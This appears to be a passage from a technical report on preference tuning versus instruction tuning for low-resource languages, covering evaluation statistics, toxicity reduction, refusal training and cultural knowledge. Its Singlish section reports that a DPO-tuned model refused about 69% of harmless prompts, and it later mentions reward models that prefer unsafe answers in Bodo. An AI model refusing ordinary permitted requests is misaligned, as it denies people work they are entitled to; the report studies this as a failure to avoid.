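A team can pilot both preference tuning and instruction tuning before committing its whole annotation budget. Collecting 1,000 response pairs, each judged once, and 233 written answers takes about 117 hours. The English results suggest that a pilot this small may favour instruction tuning, so a win for preference tuning would be more informative than a loss.

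Instruction tuning on the chosen answers works as a control for any kind of pair, and it is cheaper because it needs no new annotation. It tests whether the rejected answers added anything, as in the experiment by Geng and colleagues, but not whether the annotators should have written answers instead. The settings for either control should be chosen as carefully as those for the preference-tuned model, since a badly trained control is easy to beat.

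### What each measure misses

No single measure covers everything that preference tuning can change.

| Measure | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable instructions | Whether a program finds the requested format, length or keywords | Natural wording, accuracy and usefulness |
| AI-judged win rate | Which answer a language model prefers, on many prompts | Clumsy phrasing and local errors that the judge doesn't recognise |
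| Native-speaker comparison | Which answer people prefer | Qualities the question leaves out, and small gains if there are few prompts |
| Fluency score | How closely the text resembles native writing | Whether the answer is any good |
| Share of answers in the right language | Replies in English or a neighbouring language | How well the model writes the language |

Language identification needs some manual checking. The Finnish team's classifier labelled 22 of the instruction-tuned model's 510 answers as non-Finnish, but when the researchers read them, they found that 19 were Finnish mixed with another language. After DPO on English pairs, the classifier labelled 27 answers as non-Finnish, and five more is too few to count as language switching.

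Language switching can also distort a fluency score. Samuel and colleagues found that the score rose from 87.5% to about 93% early in the Norwegian on-policy training mostly because the model stopped answering in English. A team should therefore score fluency only on answers in the right language and report separately what share of answers are in that language.

Translated test prompts can bias any of these measures. In *Déjà Vu*, Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues (2025) took 250 prompts written by people in each of five languages, translated them into another language and back, and had GPT-4o compare two models' answers. On the original prompts, Aya Expanse 8B led Gemma 2 9B by 18 percentage points. Translation widened the lead by an average of 2 to 14 points, depending on the translation system. They suspect that training had adapted Aya Expanse to translated text. If so, a model tuned on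 translated prompts could look better on a translated test than it does to users. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) reports a similar weakness in benchmarks, where a human-translated version of a knowledge test matched human judgments of models better than a machine-translated one.

When an AI model judges win rates, it should be a different model from the one that supplied the training signal. Even then, the judge can greatly overstate a gain, as Whitehouse and colleagues found when they compared AI judges with native speakers.

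### How a 47% win rate can be a gain

If the judge can declare a tie, a win rate below 50% doesn't necessarily mean that the preference-tuned model did worse than the starting model. In each of these three invented results, the tuned model wins 94 of 200 comparisons with the starting model.

| Wins | Ties | Losses | Wins only | Ties as half a win | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94 | 0 | 106 | 47% | 47% | 47% |
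| 94 | 32 | 74 | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| 94 | 80 | 26 | 47% | 67% | 78% |

The middle row resembles Dang and colleagues' result from DPO on 50,000 prompts in 23 languages, with 47.0% wins and 37.1% losses. Human judges have produced similar figures. In *Mending the Holes* (2026), annotators compared Azerbaijani-Portuguese translations from a model before and after reinforcement learning. The trained model won 42% of comparisons, tied 34% and lost 24%. Reporting wins, ties and losses avoids the confusion.

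The counts also show how certain the gain is. If the tuned model does better on $b$ of $n$ prompts and worse on $c$, the net gain and its standard error are

$$g = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

and the 95% interval is $g \pm 1.96 \times \mathrm{SE}$. This is a special case of the paired formula that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends for comparing two models on the same questions. In the middle row, the net gain is 10 points and the standard error 6.4, so the interval runs from about −3 to +23. A lead of 20 wins on 200 prompts is encouraging but could still be luck.

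### Answer order and length

Judges may favour the answer they read first. With human judges, a team need only randomise which model's answer comes first and hide the models' names. With an AI judge, the team can show each pair in both orders and count the pair as a tie if the verdict changes.

A null test can reveal other faults in the set-up. The team samples two sets of answers from the starting model and compares them as if they came from different models. The win rate, with ties counted as half, should be close to 50%. If it is far from that, the team should look for a mistake, such as always showing the answers in the same order, before comparing different models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of check.

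Length is harder to deal with, because a longer answer may really be better. The Norwegian guidelines told annotators to ignore length, which suits a fluency test but not a test of helpfulness. A more general check is to split the results by which answer was longer. Suppose that in the middle row above, the tuned model's answer was the longer one in 120 of the 168 comparisons that had a winner:

| | Tuned model wins | Tuned model loses | Share won |
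|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned answer longer | 76 | 44 | 63% |
| Tuned answer not longer | 18 | 30 | 38% |

Here the whole gain comes from prompts where the tuned model wrote more. A native speaker should read 20 or 30 of those wins and note whether the extra text contains anything useful. The team can also repeat the comparison after asking both models to answer in at most 100 words. If the lead disappears, preference tuning has mostly taught the model to write more.

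### What 100 Basque prompts can show

DPO raised the number of correct answers from Llama-eus, the Basque-adapted model, from 23 to 30 in 100. Corral and colleagues describe the 7-point improvement as notable. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.23 \times 0.77}{100} + \frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{100}} \approx 0.062$$

Llama-eus's 7-point gain has a 95% interval of roughly −5 to +19, so the result is consistent with a large improvement, no change or a small decline. The unadapted Llama model's apparent decline, from 6 correct answers to 2, is also uncertain, with an interval of about −9 to +1. Counting each partly correct answer as half reduces Llama-eus's gain to 5 points, which slightly weakens the case for it.

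A team can calculate in advance how many prompts it needs. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning that a real gain of the assumed size would produce a statistically significant result four times in five. For a gain from 23% to 30%, the number of prompts per model is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,(0.23 \times 0.77 + 0.30 \times 0.70)}{0.07^2} \approx 620$$

With 100 prompts, the power is only about 20%, so a test of this size would usually miss a real 7-point gain.

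Both versions of the model answered the same prompts, however, so treating them as independent wastes information. Some prompts are hard for any model, and a paired analysis removes that shared difficulty by looking only at the prompts on which the result changed. It needs to know which prompts those were, and Corral and colleagues published only totals. The same totals are compatible with very different results:

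| Correct answers lost after DPO | Correct answers gained | 95% interval for the 7-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | +2 to +12 |
| 5 | 12 | −1 to +15 |
| 23 | 30 | −7 to +21 |

With so few changed answers, an exact test is safer than the approximate intervals in the table. By that test, the gain would be significant only if DPO had made at most one of the 23 previously correct answers wrong. A spreadsheet with one row per prompt and one column per model would show how many became wrong, and any team can publish one for free.

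### The Finnish result

If the 510 Finnish prompts contain 783 instructions, as the published percentages suggest, the model followed 270 of them before DPO and 296 after DPO on both languages. The gain is 3.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −1.4 to +8.1 if the samples are treated as independent. Detecting a gain of this size with 80% power would take about 3,280 instructions per model, more than four times the number in the test.

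A paired analysis could again change the conclusion. The gain would be significant if, after DPO, the model failed fewer than about 70 of the 270 instructions it had followed before. But some prompts contain several instructions, and a model that answers in the wrong format may fail all of them. In the extreme case, where the model follows either all or none of the instructions in each prompt, the test has only 510 independent items and the unpaired interval widens to roughly −3 to +9.

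The same problem arises when a team translates one set of prompts into several languages and pools the results. On a mathematics test built this way, Miller found that the correct standard error was 1.88 times the one calculated by treating each translation as a separate question. Dang and colleagues averaged results across 23 languages using translations of the same 200 prompts, so their averages are less certain than averages of 4,600 independent comparisons would be.

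Choosing the best of several results also exaggerates the gain, and the 3.3 points come from the best of three DPO runs. Testing many languages separately creates a similar problem. If tuning changed nothing, a team that tests 23 languages at the 5% threshold still has a 69% chance of at least one significant result, assuming the tests are independent. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. The Python library *evalci* (2026) offers less strict corrections, along with calculations for repeated items and sample sizes.

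Despite these calculations, small tests can still be useful. Kreutzer and colleagues compared two models on up to 500 prompts per language and found that a few Hebrew prompts were enough to tell them apart, while 300 Chinese prompts were not. The number of prompts a team needs depends on the size of the difference between the models, so the team should first decide the smallest gain worth paying for.

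### A test for a small team

The following plan uses three native speakers and 250 prompts written in the language, 50 of which are for choosing settings. Their training follows the Norwegian study, whose annotators each judged 10 examples and then discussed their disagreements.

| Task | Native-speaker hours |
|---|---|
| Writing 250 prompts, two minutes each | 8 |
| Training three judges, with 10 pairs each and a one-hour discussion | 5 |
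| Preference-tuned model against starting model, 200 pairs with three judgments each | 35 |
| Preference-tuned model against control model, 200 pairs with three judgments each | 35 |
| Total | 83 |

At $25 an hour, this costs about $2,080. The judges should say separately which answer is more helpful and which reads more naturally, with ties allowed on both questions. If the second question adds a minute per judgment, the judging will take 20 more hours.

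If ties count as half a win and about a third of the pairs end in ties, 200 prompts give 80% power to detect a true win rate of 58%. A test of this size would almost certainly detect the 67.5% win rate for fluency in the Norwegian study. Detecting a true rate of 55% with the same power would take more than 500 prompts. For gains that small, the team can check an AI judge against the 400 majority verdicts and, if it agrees with the speakers often enough, run it on a larger set of prompts.

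Dropping the comparison with the control model saves 35 hours and lowers the cost to about $1,200. The team would still learn whether its model improved, but not whether writing example answers would have been a better use of the annotators' time.

Automatic checks should come before any of the paid comparisons, because a model that fails them isn't ready for native speakers. For these, the team can reduce noise cheaply by sampling several answers to each prompt and averaging the scores for that prompt. In one of Miller's examples, four answers per question instead of one halve the variance of the average score. Four signs of failure deserve particular attention:

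- **Longer answers without better content.** The median length rises sharply, and the model wins mainly when its answer is longer.
- **Language switching.** More answers contain English or a related language than before. Someone should read every answer that the language classifier flags, since short mixed passages and classifier errors look the same in the total.
- **Lost fluency.** The fluency score falls on answers in the right language, or speakers prefer the tuned model's content but the starting model's wording. The likeliest cause is translated text among the chosen answers.
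- **Lost knowledge.** The score on a knowledge test in the language drops. In another of Miller's examples, a test needs about 970 questions to detect a 3-point difference reliably, so a small drop on a short test means little. If the drop is clear, the team can try an earlier checkpoint or a larger $\beta$.

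## Effects on safety and cultural knowledge

A chat model can do well on all of these tests and still insult people, help someone plan a crime or give a wedding guest advice that breaks local custom. Ordinary test prompts rarely cover these failures, so a helpfulness win rate is a poor measure of them. Preference tuning can reduce them or make them worse. A team with few annotators needs to know which improvements it can get from English data and which require native speakers.

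### Toxic text

The strongest evidence for relying on English data concerns toxic language. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) ran DPO on 24,576 English pairs, each with a harmless continuation of a prompt as the chosen text and a toxic one as the rejected text. They tested six models on about 1,000 prompts available in 17 languages, sampled 25 short continuations of each prompt, and used an automatic classifier, Perspective API, to identify the toxic ones.

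| Model | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% → 3.9% | 18.7 → 23.7 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% → 6.3% | 18.6 → 25.4 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% → 14.5% | 19.1 → 21.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% → 21.4% | 14.3 → 17.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% → 20.1% | 16.3 → 19.9 |
| Aya 23 8B | 56.8% → 23.2% | 15.8 → 18.3 |

A prompt counts as toxic here if at least one of its 25 continuations was toxic, so the share of toxic continuations is much lower than the share of toxic prompts. The larger models improved less, probably because the researchers trained under 2% of their parameters to save memory. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts the text, rose in every case, which suggests slightly less fluent output.

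To explain why English pairs worked in other languages, Li and colleagues looked inside mGPT. Part of each layer in such a model computes a sum:

$$\mathrm{output}(x) = \sum_j a_j(x)\, v_j$$

Each neuron's activation on a text scales a fixed vector that makes certain tokens more likely. Using a classifier trained on English comments, the researchers found 36 neurons, out of 196,608, that were active on toxic English prompts and whose vectors pointed towards toxicity. Some of these vectors promoted related words in several languages. Turning down the 36 activations cut the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. English DPO also made the same neurons less active in the other languages. The model seems to represent some toxic concepts once for many languages, so English training can suppress them in all of them.

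Tuning on English preference pairs reduces toxicity more in languages whose representations in the model closely match those of English. Li and colleagues measured this match by testing how often they could identify a sentence's English translation from mGPT's internal representation of the sentence. Across languages, this accuracy correlated with the drop in toxicity at 0.73. Romance and Germanic languages improved most. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which had the least text in mGPT's pretraining, improved least. A team could run the same test on its own language with 200 translated sentences before relying on English pairs. The study included no low-resource languages because Perspective API doesn't cover them.

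It also didn't compare DPO with instruction tuning. *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs* (2024) made that comparison and reports that DPO lowered toxicity in every model, both in English and in other languages, while instruction tuning on detoxification data raised it. Instruction tuning on one dataset reduced social bias more than DPO on another, but it also sharply reduced the models' ability to answer questions and to reply in the right language.

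### Refusing harmful requests

Avoiding abusive language is a different skill from refusing to help with a crime. Li and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which refusals learned from English carried over poorly to other languages, even Chinese.

Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025), in *Safe at the Margins*, compared ways of teaching safe behaviour in Singlish, an English creole spoken in Singapore. They started from SEA-Lion, an instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter model for Southeast Asian languages, and built prompts from posts on Singaporean forums. For each harmful prompt, GPT-4o wrote a refusal using a list of harmful Singlish terms. They used this refusal as the chosen answer and SEA-Lion's reply as the rejected one. Each harmless prompt had only one answer, which SEA-Lion wrote.

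DPO can't use the harmless prompts because it needs two answers to each. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) can, because it needs only a label of good or bad for each answer. In simplified form, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \begin{cases} 1 - \sigma\big(\beta\,(s(y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is good} \\ 1 - \sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - s(y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad} \end{cases}$$

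where $s(y)$ is the shift in log-probability from the DPO loss and $z_0$ estimates how far the whole model has moved from its starting point. With $\beta$ at 0.5, a shift of 4 and $z_0$ at 2, the loss is about 0.27 for a good answer and 0.73 for a bad one.

The researchers tested the results on 12,500 harmful and 12,500 harmless prompts, using automatic classifiers.

| Training | Toxic answers to harmful prompts | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
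|---|---|---|---|
| None (SEA-Lion) | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| SFT | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| DPO | 7.4% | 92.7% | 69.4% |
| KTO | 5.5% | 76.5% | 3.4% |
| SFT, then DPO | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% |
| SFT, then KTO | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% |
| SFT, then KTO on harmful prompts only | 8.4% | 99.3% | 30.6% |

Instruction tuning accounted for most of the drop in toxicity. Adding KTO lowered it by only another 1.1 points, and that difference may mean little. After instruction tuning, the toxic answers and the refusals add up to 108.3% of harmful prompts, so the classifiers must have labelled at least 8.3% of the answers as both. Refusals that repeat an offensive phrase could explain this. The paper's headline claim of a 99% reduction in toxicity doesn't match its table, where the best combination reduced toxicity by about 83% and had a refusal rate of 99.6%.

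The last column matters more to a team choosing a method. DPO alone produced a model that refused more than two-thirds of harmless prompts, because the preferred answer in every training pair was a refusal. KTO had the same problem when trained only on harmful prompts, so the data is the main cause. A team that prefers DPO could add pairs in which a helpful answer to a harmless prompt is preferred to a refusal. This would give DPO the examples it lacked without needing annotators, though Lim and colleagues didn't test it. For comparison, the Polish models refused 3% to 9% of harmless prompts after preference tuning.

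Singlish is also a favourable case because it shares much of its vocabulary with English and GPT-4o could write the refusals. Most smaller languages have neither advantage.

### English refusals in Basque

A team that adapts an existing chat model inherits its safety training, and Sainz and colleagues measured how much of that training remained after adaptation to Basque. They wrote 50 prompts on subjects such as drugs, self-harm and terrorism, some harmful and others that only looked harmful, and three people judged the answers. They also tested for social bias with multiple-choice questions designed to elicit stereotyped answers. The adapted models in the table were trained on Basque documents and English instructions.

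| Model | Unsafe answers, Basque | Unsafe answers, English | Bias test, Basque | Bias test, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, adapted from chat model | 24% | 16% | 70.8% | 87.1% |
| 8B, adapted from pretrained model | 44% | 20% | 51.7% | 72.4% |
| 8B, original chat model | 8% | 4% | 71.0% | 87.7% |
| 70B, adapted from chat model | 4% | 4% | 85.3% | 94.4% |
| 70B, original chat model | 20% | 8% | 84.9% | 95.3% |

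Starting from the chat model appears to have roughly halved the unsafe answers in Basque. But judging from the percentages, the test probably used only 25 harmful prompts, which would mean 6 unsafe answers instead of 11. If we treat the samples as independent, the 95% interval for this 20-point difference is about −6 to +46 points. The bias test is stronger evidence. On that test, the model trained from the chat model scored 19 points higher in Basque, compared with about 3 points higher on the general benchmarks.

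The original 8B chat model gave fewer unsafe answers in Basque than either adapted 8B model. Sainz and colleagues attribute this to its poor comprehension of Basque, which often led to incoherent but harmless answers. Improving a model's comprehension of a language may therefore worsen its safety score, because the model becomes better able to carry out harmful requests. This is another reason to use the instruction-tuned model as the baseline.

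No model refused a harmless prompt in Basque, but the test included about 25 such prompts, so the true refusal rate could be as high as 11%, which is higher than any Polish model's rate. Like the rest of the Basque study, the test can't measure what Basque preference pairs would add.

### Other low-resource languages

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) directly compares instruction tuning and preference tuning on Qwen3 8B. The table shows the share of harmful requests in MultiJail, a multilingual safety test, that got an unsafe answer.

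| Training | Thai | Bengali | Javanese | Swahili | Average, all languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 22.2% | 19.7% | 94.9% | 21.7% |
| SFT | 2.5% | 8.9% | 35.9% | 96.2% | 17.1% |
| DPO | 8.9% | 15.6% | 23.2% | 94.9% | 19.5% |
| KTO | 7.0% | 15.2% | 21.3% | 95.6% | 18.7% |

Instruction tuning had the best average here, but it nearly doubled the unsafe answers in Javanese. On a second set of prompts, KTO did slightly better, averaging 18.0% unsafe answers against 18.9% for DPO and 19.0% for instruction tuning. Neither preference tuning nor instruction tuning is clearly safer. The averages also hide the results for Swahili, where no method helped. The unsafe rate there was near 95%, so far from the rates in other languages that someone should read the answers before concluding that the model complies with harmful requests in Swahili. It might be failing in some other way that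 the test counts as unsafe.

*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) describes a more targeted approach, which trains the internal pathways that several languages share for safety. It produced fewer unsafe answers on average than instruction tuning, DPO or KTO. On MultiJail, the rate of unsafe answers fell from 49.5% to 10.8% in one lower-resource language and from 37.8% to 5.7% in another. These results support the explanation that Li and colleagues give for toxicity. However, the method takes more expertise than DPO.

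Automatic labels are especially risky for safety data. *Relic* shows reward models that score safe answers above unsafe ones in English and Hindi but do the reverse in Bodo, a low-resource language of India. On-policy training with such a reward model would make the language model more dangerous while its reward scores rose. Translation may be a safer way to filter a deployed model's inputs and outputs. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, describes work in which translating a text before classifying it worked better than using multilingual classifiers in most low-resource languages.

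### Native judgments about culture

Native preference data have the clearest advantage in cultural knowledge. *CARE* contains 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture and 31,700 answers, mostly from nine language models. The questions cover local people and things, opinions about them, social norms, everyday common sense, and language, including proverbs and slang. Native speakers ranked the answers and rated them from 1 to 10. The highest- and lowest-rated answers to each question formed a preference pair.

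The researchers tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and tested them on 150 other questions per culture. GPT-4o scored each answer out of 10 against a human reference, and its scores correlated at 0.93 with native speakers' ratings. The table shows the average change across the four models.

| Training data and method | Arabic | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on CARE pairs | +0.45 | +0.48 | +0.22 |
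| SFT on CARE questions and answers | −0.10 | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| DPO on translated UltraFeedback | +0.34 | +0.08 | – |
| DPO on translated OpenOrca | +0.15 | −0.17 | −0.21 |
| DPO on HelpSteer3 | – | −0.25 | −0.04 |

DPO on the native pairs beat instruction tuning for every model in every language. The native pairs also beat the best general-purpose dataset in 10 of the 12 cases. The Japanese version of OpenOrca, a set of synthetic English pairs, had 17 times as many pairs as CARE but lowered the scores of all four models. CARE was closer in size to the translated datasets in the other two languages, with about a third as many Arabic pairs and nearly as many Chinese pairs.

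Part of the advantage may come from the similarity between the training and test questions. But the tuned models also improved on most parts of two outside tests of cultural knowledge, so they learned more than the question style. Gains of around 0.2 points on 150 questions could still be noise.

*CARE* reports that models that already had more cultural knowledge gained more, and suggests this is because preference tuning can strengthen knowledge a model has but can't supply what is missing. Mistral 7B started at 3.53 in Chinese and gained 0.08 points, while its score on Chinese people and things fell from 3.03 to 2.43. Qwen 2.5 7B rose from 7.28 to 7.61. But Llama 3.1 8B started almost as low as Mistral and rose from 3.78 to 4.88, and it had the largest gain of any model in each of the three languages. A better interpretation is that a model needs some minimum of knowledge, which it may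 have even if its starting score is low.

Training on text in the language adds more cultural knowledge than preference tuning does. A version of Llama 3.1 8B with further Japanese pretraining and instruction tuning scored 5.69 on the Japanese questions, compared with 2.63 for the original. DPO on CARE then added another 0.32 points. A team should train on the text it has before preference tuning, both for cultural knowledge and, as with Basque, for general ability.

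### What English alignment misses in Urdu

Many tests can't separate a model's weakness in a language from its weak knowledge of a culture. In *Pak3H*, Hashmat, Naseem and Raza (2026) offer a way to do this. They translated three English test sets into Urdu, and six native speakers corrected the translations. Where a prompt depended on Western life, the annotators replaced its names, laws and institutions with Pakistani ones.

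GPT-4o-mini judged helpfulness by comparing each model's answers with reference answers in the same language. The table shows how many percentage points higher each model's win rate was in English than in Urdu.

| Model | Prompts that only needed translation | Prompts adapted to Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.1 | 9.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.9 | 14.1 |

All three models did worse in Urdu, and the gap was wider on adapted prompts. There were only 335 adapted prompts, so each figure in the last column has a margin of error of roughly 5 to 7 points, and only Llama's extra loss is reasonably clear. The judge's command of Urdu and knowledge of Pakistan may also have affected the results.

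GPT-4o-mini's combined score for truthful and informative answers fell from 70.2% in English to 50.6% in Urdu. Hashmat and colleagues describe the model as the one being tested in one place and as a judge in another, so some of the drop may reflect worse judging in Urdu.

Their safety result is weaker than it looks because no model generated new answers for the comparison. The classifier scored answers already in the source dataset, after translation and adaptation. The share classified as unsafe rose from 74.1% in English to 88.7% in Urdu, which they attribute to failing guardrails. Uncorrected machine translations of the same material scored higher, at 93.1%, so wording alone can change the result. A team that compares safety rates across languages should first run its classifier on translations of answers already known to be safe.

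This study shows that models aligned largely in English perform worse on Pakistani material. It did not include any tuning, so it does not measure how much Urdu preference pairs would help.

### Does toxicity transfer better than culture?

The evidence suggests that English preference data help more with reducing toxicity than with cultural judgment. A plausible reason is that an insult in one language usually has close counterparts in others, so a model can learn to suppress them together. English preference pairs don't cover local customs, such as what to bring to a Pakistani wedding. In *CARE*'s experiments, Llama did worse on local culture when trained only on pairs about foreign cultures than when the pairs included local ones.

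No study has trained one model on English data and measured the effects on both toxicity and cultural knowledge. The toxicity study covered languages with plenty of text and used an automatic classifier to score short continuations. The cultural study covered three widely spoken languages and used an AI judge. General preference data can also improve cultural knowledge. Translated UltraFeedback pairs produced about three-quarters of the average gain from CARE in Arabic, but less than a fifth in Chinese.

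Safety also covers more than toxicity. Refusals transfer less reliably than reductions in toxicity, and neither result is much evidence about harms specific to a place, such as sectarian insults or local scams. Li and colleagues used some prompts written to provoke culturally specific abuse, but they didn't analyse those separately.

### Where native speakers' time is best spent

For general toxicity, a team can start with English pairs and use native speakers only to test the result. If three people judge the answers to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, at two minutes per judgment, the test takes 20 hours of work and costs $500 at the worked budget's rate of $25 an hour. If 24% of the harmful prompts get unsafe answers, the margin of error is about 8 points, half that of the Basque test. The judges need the same preparation and protection from distressing material that the Polish staff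 had.

If the test reveals a problem, native speakers can help most by writing prompts and listing terms that outsiders would miss. In Singapore, local knowledge went into the forum data and the list of harmful words, while GPT-4o wrote the refusals. Speakers should also write harmless prompts that sound dangerous, because these stop a model from refusing too much.

It makes sense to begin cultural annotation with social norms and everyday common sense. Chinese speakers in the *CARE* study immediately knew the answers to 96% of the questions on norms and all of those on common sense, but only about half of those on local people and things or on language. In web searches, the best page among the top ten results scored only 2.7 out of 10 on norms and 2.9 on common sense, compared with 5.6 on people and things and 6.5 on language. People rarely write down what everyone around them knows, so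 more text may not fill this gap, but annotators can fill it without looking anything up.

A set the size of CARE's Arabic training data is affordable. Rating nine answers to each of 644 questions would take about 338 hours at 3.5 minutes per answer, or $8,450 in pay. Both figures should be lower in practice because annotators read each question only once. A team could reduce them further by rating four answers per question, but the best and worst answers would then differ less.

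Questions of value need different treatment from questions of fact. *CARE* left out highly controversial topics, and as few as two people per culture wrote and rated most of the data, which helps to explain their high agreement. When speakers disagree, a majority label discards the minority's view. Kotalawala and Jayatilleke (2026), in *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1*, fine-tuned a model on Indonesian moral dilemmas with five citizens' votes on each. Training on all five votes instead of the majority answer raised accuracy from 65.1% to 68.9%. They used instruction tuning on multiple-choice answers, so the gain may not carry over to DPO, but keeping every annotator's verdict costs nothing and lets a team try training on either all the votes or the majority answer.
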